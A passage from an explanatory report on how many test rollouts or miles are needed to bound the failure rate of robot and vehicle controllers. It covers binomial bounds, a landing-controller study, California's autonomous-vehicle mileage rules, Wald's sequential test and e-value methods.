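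|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 59 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 93 | 1 |
| 1% | 55% | 124 | 2 |
| 2% | 30% | 234 | 6 |
| 3% | 17% | about 600 | 21 |
| 4% | 9% | about 2,700 | 116 |
| 4.5% | 7% | about 11,250 | about 525 |

Showing that a controller is at least 95% reliable takes 124 rollouts if its true reliability is 99%, and about 2,700 if it is 96%.

The reason is that chance variation in the observed failure rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. Its standard deviation, the usual size of a chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). To tell 4% from 5%, this has to be well below one percentage point. To tell 4.5% from 5% it has to be about half as large, which takes about four times as many rollouts. An approximate formula for the total is

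n ≈ (1.645 √(p*(1 − p*)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p)))² / (p* − p)²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of approval. The squared gap in the denominator dominates when p is close to p*. The formula gives 2,740 for the 96% reliable controller, close to the exact answer, but it becomes unreliable when the test allows only a few failures.

Even in a very large test, chance can decide whether a controller near the limit passes. The simulated car controller of GS and colleagues failed in 4.60% of 10,000 rollouts, and narrowly failed the test of whether its failure probability was below the 5% limit. If its true failure probability was 4.60%, it would pass only about one in three repeats of the test.

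The same relative margin requires far more rollouts when the limit is stricter. A controller that fails 20% less often than the limit allows needs about 2,700 rollouts if the limit is 5%, and about 140,000 if it is 0.1%.

If the developer knows how to improve the controller, doing so can therefore take less work than testing it for longer. Reducing the true failure probability from 4% to 1% cuts the test from about 2,700 rollouts to 124, although the improved controller has to be tested on new rollouts.

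Planning also requires a guess at the true failure probability, and a wrong guess can waste the whole test. A developer who expects 1% would plan 124 rollouts with two failures allowed, for an 87% chance of approval. If the true probability is 2%, that chance is only 55%. A small pilot is of limited help because 50 rollouts without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 5.8%. It is safer to plan for a failure probability somewhat higher than the best estimate.

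*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of this kind. Its method computes a plan for growing crops in a simulated vertical farm and checks the plan in 5,000 simulated futures. The test must establish, with 99.9% overall confidence across up to eight attempts, that the risk of missing the target yield is at most 5%. By the exact binomial formula, a plan passes if it misses the target in at most 194 futures, or 3.9%. A single attempt at 95% confidence would allow 224 misses, or 4.5%, so the stricter requirement lowers the allowed miss rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

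If the method aimed for a miss rate of exactly 3.9%, about half of the plans would fail by chance. Lefringhausen and colleagues therefore aim lower. In 200 trials on simulated crops, they certified a plan in 155 and found none in the other 45. When they applied each certified plan to its intended crop, none missed the target. They calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that certified plans miss the target at most 1.9% of the time. This calculation applies the zero-failure formula to the procedure itself, and 155 outcomes were enough only because there were no failures.

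### Choosing the number by how tight the bound is

Many robotics researchers choose the number of rollouts by convention. A team at the Toyota Research Institute prescribes 50 rollouts per task on real robots and 200 in simulation. Abuelsamen notes that the team did not derive either number.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method in robotics for calculating how many rollouts are needed. It covers policies that imitate human demonstrations, which researchers commonly test in fewer than 50 rollouts. With this method, a user who sets any two of the confidence level, the number of rollouts and the tightness of the bound can compute the third.

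One measure of how tight a lower bound on the success rate is is its maximum expected shortage. The shortage is the amount by which the bound falls below the true rate. The expected shortage is the average over repetitions of the same experiment, and the maximum is the largest such average over all possible success rates. This maximum falls as the number of rollouts rises, so a computer can search for the smallest number of rollouts that meets the user's target.

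With 50 rollouts at 95% confidence, the maximum expected shortage is 0.118, which means the lower bound will understate the success rate by no more than about 12 percentage points on average. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues ran 50 rollouts of a robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, in a setting slightly different from its training. The robot succeeded 38 times, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% and would support a claim of 60% reliability. With another red object on the table, it succeeded only four times, and the lower bound was 3.5%.

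This way of planning suits someone who has little idea how good a policy is. It is less suited to a strict safety claim, because the largest shortage occurs near a success rate of one half. Reducing that shortage to one percentage point would take roughly 7,000 rollouts, while a controller that is 99% reliable needs only 124 for a good chance of meeting a 95% requirement. When the claim has a definite limit, it is better to base the number of rollouts on the chance of approval.

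Their bound is also slightly tighter than the exact binomial bound because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The usual bound is conservative because successes come in whole numbers, so the test can rarely match the chosen confidence level exactly. Adding the random number removes this conservatism. For 38 successes in 50 rollouts, the usual lower bound is 64.0%, and the randomized one can fall anywhere between 64.0% and 66.2%.

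After 40 safe rollouts out of 40, the usual method would not approve a controller against a 5% limit at 95% confidence, but the randomized method would approve it with probability 39%. Two evaluators with identical results could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and an evaluator could cheat by drawing the random number again. The randomized method does save rollouts on average, but a regulator would probably find it hard to defend an approval that depended on a random draw.

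### Choosing among several controllers

A bound holds for a controller that the developer chose before seeing the test results. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses the exact binomial bound inside a program that plans a robot's route, and states the guarantee for one fixed plan. If a developer tests several candidates and reports the bound for the one that did best, the stated confidence no longer holds.

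Vincent, Feldman and Schwager show that choosing the best of several controllers from their test results requires a statistical correction. The simplest is to divide δ, the allowed probability of error, by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, a 5% limit on the failure rate and 95% overall confidence, a zero-failure test then needs 104 rollouts per candidate instead of 59. The developer can also choose the best controller on one set of rollouts, then run 59 new rollouts on that controller alone.

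Deciding which of two controllers is better requires a separate calculation. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives a figure of 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts for a difference of five percentage points, and finds that researchers typically run 10 to 20. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) makes comparisons more efficient by using graded scores and checking the results as they arrive.

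These figures don't apply to a safety limit. *PhAIL* also calculates that estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 rollouts, assuming the rate may be near one half. If all 380 rollouts were safe, they would support a claim that the controller fails less than 0.8% of the time.

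## What fixed numbers of rollouts and miles establish

Developers and regulators often choose an amount of testing, such as 100 simulated landings, 50,000 test miles or 50 attempts at a robot task, before they decide what claim it should support. Judging a controller's reliability from these tests also requires a failure limit, a confidence level and a count of the failures. Depending on the requirement, 100 rollouts can provide ample evidence or almost none.

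### Twelve landing controllers

Jiang and Yang trained their landing controllers in a simplified two-dimensional simulator, where an aircraft-like vehicle adjusts its thrust and pitch to reach a target. The starting altitude, speed and pitch, the sensor noise and the outside disturbances all vary randomly between rollouts. A landing is safe only if, at touchdown, the position error, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch are within set limits and each of the two landing legs has sufficient ground contact.

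The study covers 12 checkpoints, which are frozen copies of a controller saved at different stages of training. Ten came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, after 1 to 10 million training steps. The other two came from soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, after 1 and 2 million steps.

From rollout 30 to rollout 100, the evaluator approves the controller if the posterior probability that it meets the 95% requirement reaches 0.95, rejects it if that probability is 0.05 or lower, and otherwise continues testing.

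| Checkpoint | Reported success rate | Posterior probability of meeting 95% | Rollouts before stopping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO-3M | 82.1% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-6M | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | None |
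| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | None |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

The success rate fell from 94.1% to 87.2% between 7 and 8 million training steps, so a good result for one checkpoint would not have reliably predicted the result for the next.

PPO-10M succeeded more often than required, but it got no verdict. Jiang and Yang compare their Bayesian rule with a simpler one that approves any controller whose observed success rate exceeds 95%, which PPO-10M would have passed. But the simpler rule gives little protection. Over 100 landings, a controller with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass it about 44% of the time. The Bayesian rule would approve the same controller about 8% of the time, which is more than one would expect from its 0.95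 threshold, because the evaluator checks the results after every rollout.

### Why 100 landings left so little room

After 100 rollouts, 99 safe landings give a posterior probability of 0.9645 that the controller meets a 95% safe-landing requirement, and 98 give only 0.886. A controller that reaches the end of the test therefore needs at least 99 safe landings to show that it meets the requirement. Although the requirement permits one failed landing in 20, the test allows only one in 100 because it is short.

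This also explains why PPO-10M got no verdict. Its posterior probability of 0.5729 corresponds to 96 safe landings and four failures. It would have needed 80 more safe landings in a row to be approved. If its true success rate is 95.7%, it had about a 3% chance of achieving that. A fixed-length test with an 80% chance of approving such a controller would take about 5,700 rollouts.

With a maximum of 100 rollouts, the stated rule also fails to approve some controllers that are clearly better than required. A controller that lands safely 99% of the time has a 79% chance of approval. One that lands safely 98% of the time has only a 49% chance, although it fails less than half as often as the requirement allows.

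The minimum of 30 rollouts never delays an approval, because even 30 safe landings in a row give a posterior probability of only 0.80, which is too low for approval. It does prevent hasty rejections. A single failure in the first six landings would otherwise be enough to reject a controller, whereas rejection at rollout 30 takes at least four failures.

Jiang and Yang don't offer 30 and 100 as universal requirements, and they add that a longer test might change the verdicts on controllers near the limit. The table below shows how poorly the two numbers transfer when the required reliability is raised. It keeps every other setting the same and assumes a controller that never fails.

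| Required reliability | Posterior probability after 30 safe landings | After 100 safe landings | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 99% | Approval at landing 58 |
| 99% | 27% | 64% | No verdict |
| 99.9% | 3% | 10% | Rejection at landing 30 |

The surprising last row follows from the uniform prior, which gives a controller only a 0.1% chance of being 99.9% reliable. Thirty safe landings raise that chance to just 3%, below the 5% rejection threshold. A developer who copied these settings for a 99.9% requirement would therefore reject every controller, even a perfect one, by the 30th landing. Approval takes at least 2,994 safe landings, so the developer would have to raise the maximum number of landings and either raise the minimum or lower the rejection threshold.

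### A discrepancy in the approval of SAC-2M

The reported approval of SAC-2M at rollout 74 does not fit the stated rule. With a uniform prior, approval comes at rollout 58 if no landing has failed, or at rollout 92 if one has. Two failures would delay it to rollout 123, beyond the maximum.

At rollout 74 with one failure, the posterior probability is about 0.89. A lower approval threshold of 0.90 would not explain the result either, because approval would then come at rollout 44 or 76. The paper does not include the sequence of outcomes or the code, so the cause is unknown.

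The success rates include 95.7% and 94.1%, which a test of 100 landings can't produce. Yet all 12 posterior probabilities, including those for controllers that the evaluator rejected after 30 to 32 rollouts, match what 100 landings would give if each success rate were rounded to a whole percentage. The success rates probably come from more than 100 rollouts, and the posterior probabilities from a separate calculation for 100.

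If PPO-10M's 95.7% came from 1,000 landings, and the calculation used all of them, the posterior probability that the controller meets the requirement would be about 0.83 instead of 0.57. That is still too low for approval.

The discrepancy casts more doubt on the reported stopping point than on the verdict on SAC-2M. If that controller did land safely 99 times in its first 100 attempts, the rule would have approved it at rollout 58 or 92. Jiang and Yang acknowledge a more general limitation. They did not repeat the whole procedure many times to measure how often it approves controllers that fall short, so the results illustrate how the rule works but don't establish its error rate.

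### California's mileage thresholds

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for automated vehicles in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer of driverless vehicles must test them with a human driver in the seat, then without one, before applying to put them into commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles (those rated at 10,001 pounds or more).

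The law firm Covington puts the total test distance required before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and 1 million for a heavy one. The trade publication FreightWaves, in *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, gives a total of 500,000 miles for trucks, but the regulation requires that distance in each of the two phases. The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (Article 3.8) set lower minimums for vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour and for manufacturers that want to change the conditions of an existing permit.

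The 3/n approximation for failure-free rollouts also works for miles if events occur independently and at a constant rate. At 95% confidence, m miles without an event give an upper bound of about 3/m events per mile. The table applies this bound to California's minimums.

| Requirement | Minimum miles | Upper bound on the event rate if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 miles |
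| Light vehicle, change to a deployment permit | 25,000 | 1 in 8,300 miles |
| Light vehicle, one test phase | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 miles |
| Heavy vehicle, change to a deployment permit | 250,000 | 1 in 83,500 miles |
| Heavy vehicle, one test phase | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 miles |

An assurance of no more than one serious collision per 16,700 miles is very weak. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have about 3,000 serious collisions annually. The true rate may be much lower, but 50,000 miles without a collision isn't enough to show that. A car that averages one serious collision every 100,000 miles would still have a 61% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one.

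Even these bounds assume that the test miles were free of collisions. The manufacturer has to certify that it drove the miles, but it can meet the minimum even if collisions occurred. With one collision in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the collision rate rises to about one in 10,500 miles. With five, it rises to about one in 4,800.

Applicants for deployment also have to send the department collision reports, records of hard braking and, for driverless vehicles, reports of any that became stuck in a traffic lane. The department can use these to judge how serious the events were, which it couldn't do from a count of miles alone.

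### What the mileage is for

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department based the 50,000-mile threshold on test data from manufacturers that already had driverless testing permits. The department based the 500,000-mile threshold for heavy vehicles on fleet testing in other jurisdictions, and considered a higher number appropriate because trucks generally travel faster and farther. It set a lower threshold for low-speed vehicles because their routes are more limited. It did not derive these thresholds from a calculation of acceptable risk.

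According to the same document, reaching the minimum shows that a manufacturer has "sufficient experience to apply" for a driverless testing permit. The department states that it will decide each application on all the evidence, not on the mileage alone. The 50,000 miles are therefore a condition for applying and don't represent a maximum collision rate that the department has found acceptable.

The safety case has to supply most of the argument for safety. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the testing rules (Article 3.7) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. It must cover subjects such as hardware and software failures, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the manufacturer's process for managing risk. The department must also be satisfied that the testing shows no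 unreasonable risk before it grants a deployment permit. Covington notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so even an approved safety case does not correspond to a known limit on failures.

California DMV also restricts where manufacturers drive the miles required for a driverless testing permit. Light vehicles must complete all their required miles on California's public roads, because the department considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. Heavy vehicles may complete up to 400,000 of their 500,000 miles elsewhere, in the same or comparable conditions. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable conditions as similar in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings.

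If the out-of-state miles are as informative as those in California, 500,000 miles without an event give a bound of one event per 167,000 miles. If they are irrelevant, only the 100,000 California miles count, and the bound is one event per 33,400 miles. The reviewer's judgement about whether the two sets of roads are comparable can therefore change the bound by a factor of five.

In the first phase, a human driver has to watch the road and take over immediately when necessary, so a collision-free record reflects the performance of the car and the driver together. To estimate how the car would do alone, someone has to judge which takeovers prevented a collision.

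Manufacturers used to report every time the driver or the system switched off automated driving. The new rules limit these reports to takeovers caused by a system failure, because the California DMV concluded that the old reports, which included precautionary and routine takeovers, gave little useful information about safety. This limit makes sense for monitoring, but a developer who wants to bound the failure rate can't assume that a precautionary takeover was a success. The cautious choice is to count it as a failure unless a reconstruction shows that the car would have driven safely without the takeover.

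The manufacturer can also meet the mileage requirement with miles driven by different versions of the driving software. If the software changed after 40,000 miles, only the last 10,000 were driven by the controller the manufacturer now wants to deploy. The earlier miles may still show that the company can run a test programme safely, which fits the purpose of an entry requirement.

### Rollout counts in robot learning

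Researchers who train robot arms instead mostly use fixed numbers of rollouts to report a success rate or compare two policies. The usual numbers are small, starting at about 10 rollouts per condition. At the upper end, the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 rollouts per task on real robots and 200 in simulation to evaluate large behavior models, which are policies trained on many manipulation tasks.

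Counts in this range support the following claims about a single policy, at 95% confidence and for the conditions tested:

| Rollouts | Upper bound on failure probability if all succeed | Lower bound on success probability if 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 49% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 68% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 72% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 75% |

Eight successes in 10 rollouts don't show that the policy works more than half the time. Fifty rollouts narrow the range of plausible success rates considerably, but 50 successes out of 50 fall just short of showing 95% reliability. The 200 simulated rollouts could show 98% reliability if all of them succeeded, but only in the simulator.

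Researchers seldom need such a claim. They usually want to know whether a new training method beats an old one, so the size of the difference matters more than the failure limit. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 356 rollouts per policy. By the same calculation, 50 rollouts per policy give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to about 85%, and 200 give the same chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to about 73%.

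Fifty rollouts are therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who expects a large improvement, but they are too few to reliably distinguish a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 93% of the time. A policy that does better in such a comparison may still fail far too often to operate near people.

### Arguments for fixed numbers

Results are easier to compare when laboratories run the same number of rollouts. If one laboratory reports nine successes in 10 attempts and another reports 170 in 200, the first has the higher success rate but much weaker evidence. If both run 50 rollouts, readers can compare the scores without adjusting for sample size. But the tasks, starting positions and definition of success also have to match, and differences in these can easily outweigh any benefit from equal numbers.

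Fixed numbers also make it easier to predict how long testing will take. Suppose a robot attempt takes three minutes, including the time to reset the scene. Testing two policies on 10 tasks with 50 rollouts each then takes 50 hours of robot time. A laboratory can book the robot and staff for that, which would be harder if the number of rollouts depended on success rates that nobody knew yet. The drawback is that weak controllers use as many rollouts as strong ones. The 12 landing tests took 548 rollouts, but would have taken 1,200 if each had run to 100.

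Perhaps the best reason to fix the number of rollouts or miles in advance is that it makes the result harder to manipulate. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80%, and a team runs three sets of 50 rollouts but reports only the best set. The reported rate will be almost five percentage points too high on average. Announcing the number beforehand prevents this only if the team also commits to counting the first 50 rollouts, however they turn out. Even a somewhat arbitrary number can serve this purpose, as long as nobody can change it after seeing the results.

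A regulator can easily check a minimum and apply it equally to all applicants, and companies can plan for it. FreightWaves reports that Aurora Innovation, PlusAI and other companies welcomed the clarity of California's rules, although they supported the rules as a whole and not specifically the mileage requirement. At least 26 other states take a less prescriptive approach.

A mileage minimum also gives frequent faults time to appear. A fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles, so the test is a useful screen for common problems with sensors, maps or braking. A fault that occurs on average once in a million miles has only about a 5% chance of appearing over the same distance.

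### Where a fixed number misleads

The main objection to fixed numbers is that they stay the same when the stakes change. California's threshold for a light vehicle is 50,000 miles per phase whether the company plans to run 20 cars or 20,000. At the same collision rate, the larger fleet will have 1,000 times as many collisions. The department can still consider the expected fleet size in the safety case.

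A threshold can also encourage companies to collect the easiest miles that qualify. The rules counter this by requiring testing throughout the intended operating conditions, but they don't specify how many miles should be at night, in rain or at difficult junctions. Two companies could therefore meet the same minimum with very different evidence. Separate minimums for each important condition would be harder to meet with easy driving, but also harder to write and enforce.

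Fixed numbers mislead most when people treat a minimum for entry as proof of reliability. Suppose a city will allow a driverless shuttle only if its developer shows, at 95% confidence, that it has no more than one injury collision per 100,000 miles. The developer needs about 300,000 miles without such a collision. Driving 50,000 miles might entitle the developer to apply for a permit, but that is only a sixth of the miles needed to support the claim. The city can keep both the minimum mileage and the collision limit if it states them separately.

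The same number can also be too high. If a laundry-sorting robot drops a shirt, someone can pick it up, so a developer may be content to show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, which takes 29 rollouts without a failure. Requiring 100 because a landing study used 100 would more than triple the work to show more reliability than the developer needs.

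## Deciding when to stop as results come in

An evaluator who checks results as they arrive can often decide sooner than a fixed-length test allows. But the fixed-length calculations assume one decision after a planned number of runs, so their stated confidence no longer holds if the evaluator can approve the controller at several points during the test.

### How repeated looks add error

Suppose a landing controller's true reliability is exactly 95%, the lowest that Jiang and Yang accept. If the evaluator runs 100 landings and applies their approval threshold only at the end, the controller passes if it fails at most once, which happens 3.7% of the time. Jiang and Yang's evaluator instead checks after every landing from the 30th to the 100th, and would approve the same controller 7.8% of the time.

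The 7.8% is the sum of two probabilities. A controller is approved at landing 58 if it has had no failures, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%. A controller with one failure in its first 58 landings is approved at landing 92 if it has no further failures, which adds 58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹¹, or 2.7%.

The extra approvals arise because an evaluator who checks constantly can stop after a lucky streak, and that approval is final even if the controller would have failed later. Of the 95% reliable controllers that pass at landing 58, only 37% would still have had at most one failure by landing 100.

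A longer validation horizon makes this worse. If the evaluator continues to landing 123, where two failures are acceptable, the chance of approval rises to 9.7%, and by landing 152 it is 11.0%. With no horizon and no rejections, a controller exactly at the limit would be certain to be approved eventually, because its observed failure rate keeps drifting above and below 5% and sooner or later falls far enough below to cross the threshold.

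Checking results during the test does not change the false-approval rate if the checks can only end the test without approval. Suppose the plan allows at most one failure in 93 rollouts. The evaluator can stop at the second failure because the controller can no longer pass. The test then takes an average of 39 rollouts for a controller that fails 5% of the time, and 85 for one that fails 1% of the time.

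### Whether the stopping rule should matter

A Bayesian can reply that stopping in response to the results is not a problem, because the posterior depends on the prior and the numbers of successes and failures, not on the reason for stopping. A given sequence of n rollouts with k failures has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ whether or not the evaluator planned to stop there. The decision to stop depends only on results already seen, so it adds no information about p.

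This argument holds if the prior is correct. If failure probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes, Jiang and Yang's rule would approve about 2.4% of all controllers. About 4.9% of those approvals would be wrong, even if testers checked the results after every landing. That is within the 5% limit that the threshold was set to meet.

The rule can mislead when the controllers submitted for testing don't resemble the prior. If every team submits a controller that fails 6% of the time, the rule approves 4.0% of them, and all of those approvals are wrong. Developers tend to train until a controller looks just good enough, so many candidates can realistically be close to the limit. Jiang and Yang define "false-approval risk" as one minus the posterior probability of meeting the requirement. Any error in the prior carries over into that figure, whereas a false-approval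 rate calculated at each possible value of p doesn't use a prior.

A regulator has good reason to ask for the second kind of figure, because it judges many applicants, doesn't know how good their products are on average, and has to expect that some will choose a favourable prior or a favourable moment to stop. Drug regulators face the same problem in clinical trials. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published non-binding draft guidance on Bayesian trials. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarises the agency's expectations: explicit success criteria, a justified prior, and an advance study, often by simulation, of how the design performs. The paper also discusses where developers can calibrate a Bayesian design to traditional error rates.

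The draft of ICH E20, an international guideline on trials that may change after interim results, takes a similar position. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*, quote it as applying the same principles to Bayesian and other methods. One of those principles is to limit the chance of an erroneous conclusion. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs trials, objects that preventing false approvals is only part of a regulator's job, since the public also loses when a good treatment stays off the market. The objection also applies to a controller that would replace a more dangerous one. It is a reason to choose the permitted error rate carefully and to calculate the rate of false rejections too, but it doesn't remove the need to know the error rate.

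The landing rule would be easy to calibrate. Raising its approval threshold from 0.95 to 0.965 cuts the false-approval rate at the limit from 7.8% to 3.6%. However, a controller can then be approved within 100 landings only if it has no failures in the first 65, so the chance of approval for a controller that lands safely 99% of the time drops from 79% to 52%.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test for this situation in the 1940s. The evaluator can check the results after every rollout because the test's thresholds account for the added chance of error from repeated checks. The evaluator names two failure probabilities, one too high and one comfortably low, and sets the permitted chance of a wrong verdict for each.

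Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.01, with errors of 5% each. After every rollout the evaluator updates the ratio

R = (probability of the results if p = 0.01) / (probability of the results if p = 0.05)

R starts at 1. A safe rollout multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The evaluator approves when R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, rejects when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another rollout.

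Without a failure, approval takes

ln(19) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.944 / 0.0412 = 71.4

so it comes at rollout 72. Each failure costs ln(5)/0.0412, or about 39 additional successes. Approval therefore comes at rollout 112 with one failure and at rollout 152 with two. The evaluator rejects if the second failure comes within the first 8 rollouts, the third within 48 or the fourth within 88.

Wald also estimated the test's average length by dividing the average final value of ln R by its average change per rollout. This gives 107 rollouts for a controller that fails 1% of the time and 64 for one that fails 5% of the time. These figures are somewhat too low because the estimate assumes that R stops exactly on a threshold, while a single failure usually carries R well past the rejection line. An exact calculation gives 113 and 79. A fixed-length test with both errors at 5% takes 181 rollouts and allows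 up to four failures, so Wald's test is still 38% shorter on average for the good controller and 56% shorter for the bad one.

The test gives no guarantee for controllers whose failure probability lies between the two chosen values, 1% and 5%. A controller that fails 2.5% of the time easily meets a 5% limit, yet the evaluator would reject it 46% of the time, after 158 rollouts on average. A rejection means the results fit a failure probability of 5% much better than one of 1%, but it doesn't show that the controller exceeds the limit.

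A cap on the number of rollouts can leave only one chance for approval. If the cap is 100, the controller must complete the first 72 rollouts without a failure, because the next chance for approval comes at rollout 112.

| True failure probability | Approved by rollout 100 | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5% | 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 70% | 28% |

The false-approval rate falls to half of what the developer was willing to accept, and half of the good controllers go without a verdict. Twelve more rollouts, for a horizon of 112, would raise the good controller's chance of approval to 72%, with a false-approval rate of still only 3.7%. With a horizon of 152, the figures are 84% and 4.3%. A developer who uses Wald's test should therefore set the horizon at one of the points where approval becomes possible, since the rollouts between them can only produce rejections.

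### E-values and anytime-valid bounds

Wald's test requires a guess at how good the controller is. E-values are a more flexible way to weigh evidence as it accumulates. An e-value is easiest to understand as the running total of a bet against the claim that the controller is too dangerous.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants to show that a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted in less than 10% of its steps. The bet starts with a stake of 1. Each step where this happens multiplies the stake by 0.55, and every other step multiplies it by 1.05.

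If the true risk is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If the risk is higher, the stake tends to shrink. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. Ville's inequality extends this bound to the whole sequence of bets, so if the risk is 10% or more, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after each step and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which in this example takes 62 steps if there are no errors.

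The guarantee limits how often a bad controller passes. *Beyond Binary Success*, which also uses Ville's inequality, but to compare robot policies, states its theorem as a limit on the probability that a positive verdict is wrong. Ville's inequality doesn't imply this second limit, for the same reason that 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right.

Wald's ratio R is a bet of this kind. If the failure probability is 5%, its average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. With a target of 20 instead of 19, the evaluator approves the controller after 73 safe rollouts. The evaluator could bet more boldly, on a controller that never fails. Each safe rollout then multiplies the stake by 1/0.95, and the stake reaches 20 after 59 safe rollouts, as in the zero-failure test. But a single failure permanently reduces the stake to zero. A more cautious bet, on a failure probability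 of 3%, loses less of the stake with each failure but needs 144 safe rollouts.

An evaluator who doesn't know which bet to make can divide the stake among all of them. Spreading it evenly over every failure probability below 0.05 gives, after k failures in n rollouts,

E = (1/0.05) ∫ (p/0.05)ᵏ ((1 − p)/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp, from p = 0 to 0.05

With no failures this becomes

E = 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ)

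which is 19.5 after 87 safe rollouts and 20.3 after 88. Approval therefore takes 88 failure-free rollouts instead of 59. The table compares the point at which each method would approve a controller against a 5% limit.

| Failures so far | Fixed-length test | Landing study's rule | Wald's test, 1% against 5% | Evenly spread bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 58 | 72 | 88 |
| 1 | 93 | 92 | 112 | 134 |
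| 2 | 124 | 123 | 152 | 174 |
| Chance of approving a 5% controller by then | at most 5%, using one row only | 9.7% | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The landing rule requires almost the same numbers as the fixed-length test, but more bad controllers pass it because it applies every row in turn instead of only one.

The evenly spread bet has used less than half of its permitted 5% error after 174 rollouts, because it reserves the rest for possible later looks. *Beyond Binary Success* describes this unused error as a general weakness of anytime-valid methods. Reserving error is reasonable if nobody knows how long testing will go on, but wasteful if testing is certain to end at 100 rollouts.

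Running such a bet against every possible failure limit at once gives an anytime-valid bound, the lowest limit at which the stake has reached 20. After n rollouts without a failure, the evenly spread bet gives a bound of about 4.5/n, compared with 3/n for a test of fixed length. Showing a failure limit of one in a thousand therefore takes about 4,500 safe rollouts instead of 2,995. But the developer can check the bound every day and publish it repeatedly as testing continues, with at most a 5% chance that it is ever too low.

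### Sequential comparison of robot policies

Most recent sequential methods in robotics are designed for a different problem, deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP. The evaluator first fixes the permitted error and the maximum number of trials. A program then checks every possible pair of success counts after each trial and marks as many as it can as stopping points, while keeping the accumulated chance of a wrong verdict within an allowance that grows equally with each trial. It does this before the robot moves, so the results can't influence the stopping rule. If the evidence is still weak when the trials run out, the evaluator declares no winner.

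When a real robot folded a towel, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version trained for longer succeeded in 92%. STEP and two other sequential methods needed 17 to 23 trials per policy to detect the difference, depending on the method and the maximum number of trials chosen. None of the methods could distinguish, in 100 trials per policy, two policies that placed a carrot on a plate with success rates eight percentage points apart. They also could not confirm a nine-point gap between one policy's results in two settings that differed in how often distracting objects were present. When Snyder and colleagues applied an ordinary fixed-length test after every trial, its error rate exceeded the stated level, as with the landing rule.

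STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the other sequential methods. Part of its advantage comes from having the maximum number of trials set in advance, so it can use its whole error allowance by then. An anytime-valid test has to keep some of its allowance for any trials that might follow.

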